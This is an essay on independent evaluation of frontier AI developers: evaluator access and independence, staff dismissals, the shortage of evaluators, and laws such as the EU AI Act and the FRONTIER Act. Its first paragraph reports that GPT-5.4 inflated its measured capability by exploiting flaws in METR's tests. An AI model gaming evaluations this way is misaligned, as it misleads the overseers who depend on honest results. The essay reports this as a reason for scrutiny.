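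Readers still need to know how evaluators reached a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from METR's tests of GPT-5.4. At first the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 13 hours. After people reviewed its work and discounted the successes it got by exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI wants reports to describe such checks, subject to security and confidentiality concerns. That exception is reasonable, but the company could apply it too broadly if it also decides what counts as confidential.

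A company can also shape a report without redacting it. According to Tom's Guide, METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the published summary of METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. Readers couldn't tell from the disclosure whether Anthropic had corrected a typo or softened a criticism. Publishing the evaluator's draft after a fixed delay, with the dangerous details still removed, would let them see what changed.

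The forum has tried to standardise such disclosures in AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with a checklist that evaluators fill in. The standard has already let readers see how rushed one assessment was, though it didn't get the evaluator any more time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got four days. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

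The checklist's conflict-of-interest questions are less useful. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's question covers only evaluators who *simultaneously* work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer no. One evaluator in a November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and the checklist answer was still "No". Bak-Coleman's evidence is METR's own disclosure elsewhere in the assessment, which the standard did not require, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have left it out.

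AEF-1 could easily close that gap by asking about competing interests over the previous 48 months, as the journal PNAS does, and about job offers as well. Bak-Coleman's objection that evaluators want the company to invite them back is harder to address. An evaluator may soften a report to keep her access even if she has no shares, job offer or fee. More disclosure can't remove that incentive while the company can choose someone else.

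### Conversations with staff

The letter calls for candid, one-on-one conversations between evaluators and relevant staff. A few weeks later, in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

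The two accounts may be compatible. If an employee sent an evaluator a document without permission, the company could call it mishandling information and the employee could call it helping with a safety review. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping employees from sharing whatever they like. But employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less than the rules allow, whichever account is correct.

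Even a moderate increase in fear could greatly reduce an evaluator's chance of learning about a problem. Suppose five engineers know that their team skipped a safety test, and each has a 30% chance of telling the evaluator, independently of the others. The evaluator then has an 83% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals lower each engineer's chance of telling her to 5%, her chance of hearing about it falls to 23%.

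OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo made the line clearer, but only by giving the company control over who could talk. A better rule would list in advance what any employee may tell an evaluator, and ban punishment for staying within the list. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. Their proposal protects assessors, but employees need similar protection because they would lose their jobs if dismissed, whereas evaluators could return to their own organisations.

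### Protecting secrets

The signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and physical spaces as highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have fallen short of this because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes access expensive and annoying to grant.

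Their fear of leaks is partly justified. METR works with both companies, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers besides Anthropic. An evaluator who has learned how OpenAI trains its models will still know it when she visits a competitor. Ownership can create the same problem. Anthropic bought a stake in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now working inside OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but Bak-Coleman notes that the standard bars only the company under evaluation, not its competitors, from controlling the evaluator. The public announcements don't indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

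Engineers already move between AI companies and take what they know with them. A few dozen evaluators under strict confidentiality agreements would add fairly little to the risk of leaks. The companies can reduce it further by keeping files on their own devices, as OpenAI did in the summer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure computing environments and methods for analysing encrypted data. These protect files and model weights, but not what an evaluator remembers. Separate teams for competing companies would help with that, as would a waiting period before an evaluator moves from one company to another, though both measures would need more evaluators.

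### Are there enough evaluators?

There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026. By comparison, CNBC notes that the leading AI companies have raised tens of billions of dollars and employ thousands of people.

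The number of evaluators needed depends on the task. Apollo has six people at OpenAI, so similar teams at five companies would need only 30. The signatories want several organisations at each company, covering different risks. If two organisations covered each of four risks, and each organisation sent three people, one company would need 24 evaluators and five would need 120. That would be possible, but it is more than twice METR's present staff, and some would have to be experts in biology or computer security whom the companies also want to hire.

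More money would help, but evaluators also need time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that companies often give outsiders just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, said companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal mandate would change this.

Governments could do the evaluations themselves. Commenting on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says this might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry, since there are only about five frontier companies. It also warns that a rule requiring government approval will work only as well as the agency can keep up with new models. The Federation of American Scientists prefers accredited private auditors because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies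 more exposed to partisan influence. Neither choice guarantees independence, because a private auditor may fear losing a client and a government evaluator may fear angering a president who wants a particular company to succeed.

### What happens if a company refuses?

Under a voluntary arrangement, a company that refuses or ends access faces mostly embarrassment. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has opened an industry-wide probe of AI companies. But a company could avoid a charge of deception by announcing that it has changed its policy.

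The White House accord of 29 September adds little. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document, under which each company should work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An auditor who read documents off site would satisfy that wording. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* describes a later open letter whose signatories considered such voluntary commitments inadequate.

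| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Must evaluators work inside the company? | Who chooses them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed; voluntary | No | The company |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed into law in September | No such duty reported | Probably the company |
| EU AI Act | In force; detailed access rules in draft in April | No, but officials can demand deep access | The European Commission |
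| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | No; outside bodies would verify safety | Probably the company, from approved bodies |
| Amodei's principles | Outline for a law | Yes | Unsettled |

The European Commission has the strongest powers of these. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine companies that refuse access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act mentions access through a model's ordinary software interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that a draft implementing act would specify that this includes model weights, the computers that run the model, and every level of access the company gives its own employees.

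A company with a turnover of €20 billion would face a maximum fine of €600 million, and it might rather pay that than reveal a violation worth €1 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which could cost the company far more. But these powers are for occasional evaluations, and they don't place anyone inside the company between evaluations. According to NPR, the Act recommends that large developers hire outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

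The two Californian laws build up the supply of evaluators. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether AI companies meet safety criteria. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bills. Around the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed them, NPR reported that no law yet required third-party evaluation. The laws' main effect may therefore be to help willing companies find qualified evaluators.

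An early version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That kind of reward could attract companies that are beyond the reach of penalties, but if certification were lenient, it could also protect careless companies from lawsuits by people they harmed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

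Anthropic backed Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* grouped in June with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a transparency bill. A duty to disclose gives evaluators published claims to check, but doesn't by itself give them a right to enter the company. Companies can also write disclosures that promise very little. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its own safety policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally.

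Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July. It would have independent experts judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the bill matters because it would create a market for verification, drawing in engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. A market would help with the shortage of evaluators, but it could also reward lenient verifiers if companies chose among them. Freedman, whose organisation helped to draft the bill, says government oversight is necessary to stop evaluators from "rubber-stamping" to keep their clients. Licensing can eventually remove a dishonest verifier, but the threat of losing a licence didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

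### Amodei's proposal for a law

Only Amodei's proposal would require a company to let evaluators work inside it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a broader limit on the pace of progress. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the government could block models that testing showed to be unsafe.

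Amodei's proposal goes further than the framework Anthropic published in June, which would have required the largest developers to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months but let them choose the evaluator. The framework applied to developers that used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research.

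Anthropic's conduct gives some reason for caution. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he says complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Earlier that autumn, however, a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law. According to Mowshowitz, the draft was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the draft may have been an opening bid. In either case, Congress will write the law, and companies will lobby over the details.

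If the government can block only models that fail a test, a company could gain by keeping evaluators out or making the test hard to carry out. A law could instead bar a company from releasing a model until evaluators confirm that they had the access they needed. Delay would then cost the company money, whereas now it mostly wastes evaluators' time. Companies would reasonably object that a slow or hostile evaluator could hold up a safe product for months. A deadline for the evaluator and a quick appeal to a regulator would limit that danger.

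A ban on release would not restrict a model that the company planned to use only internally. Amodei's fourth principle might restrict that use, because it could require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. An embedded evaluator could check that the company waited, but a regulator would need the power to stop the internal use if the company locked her out.
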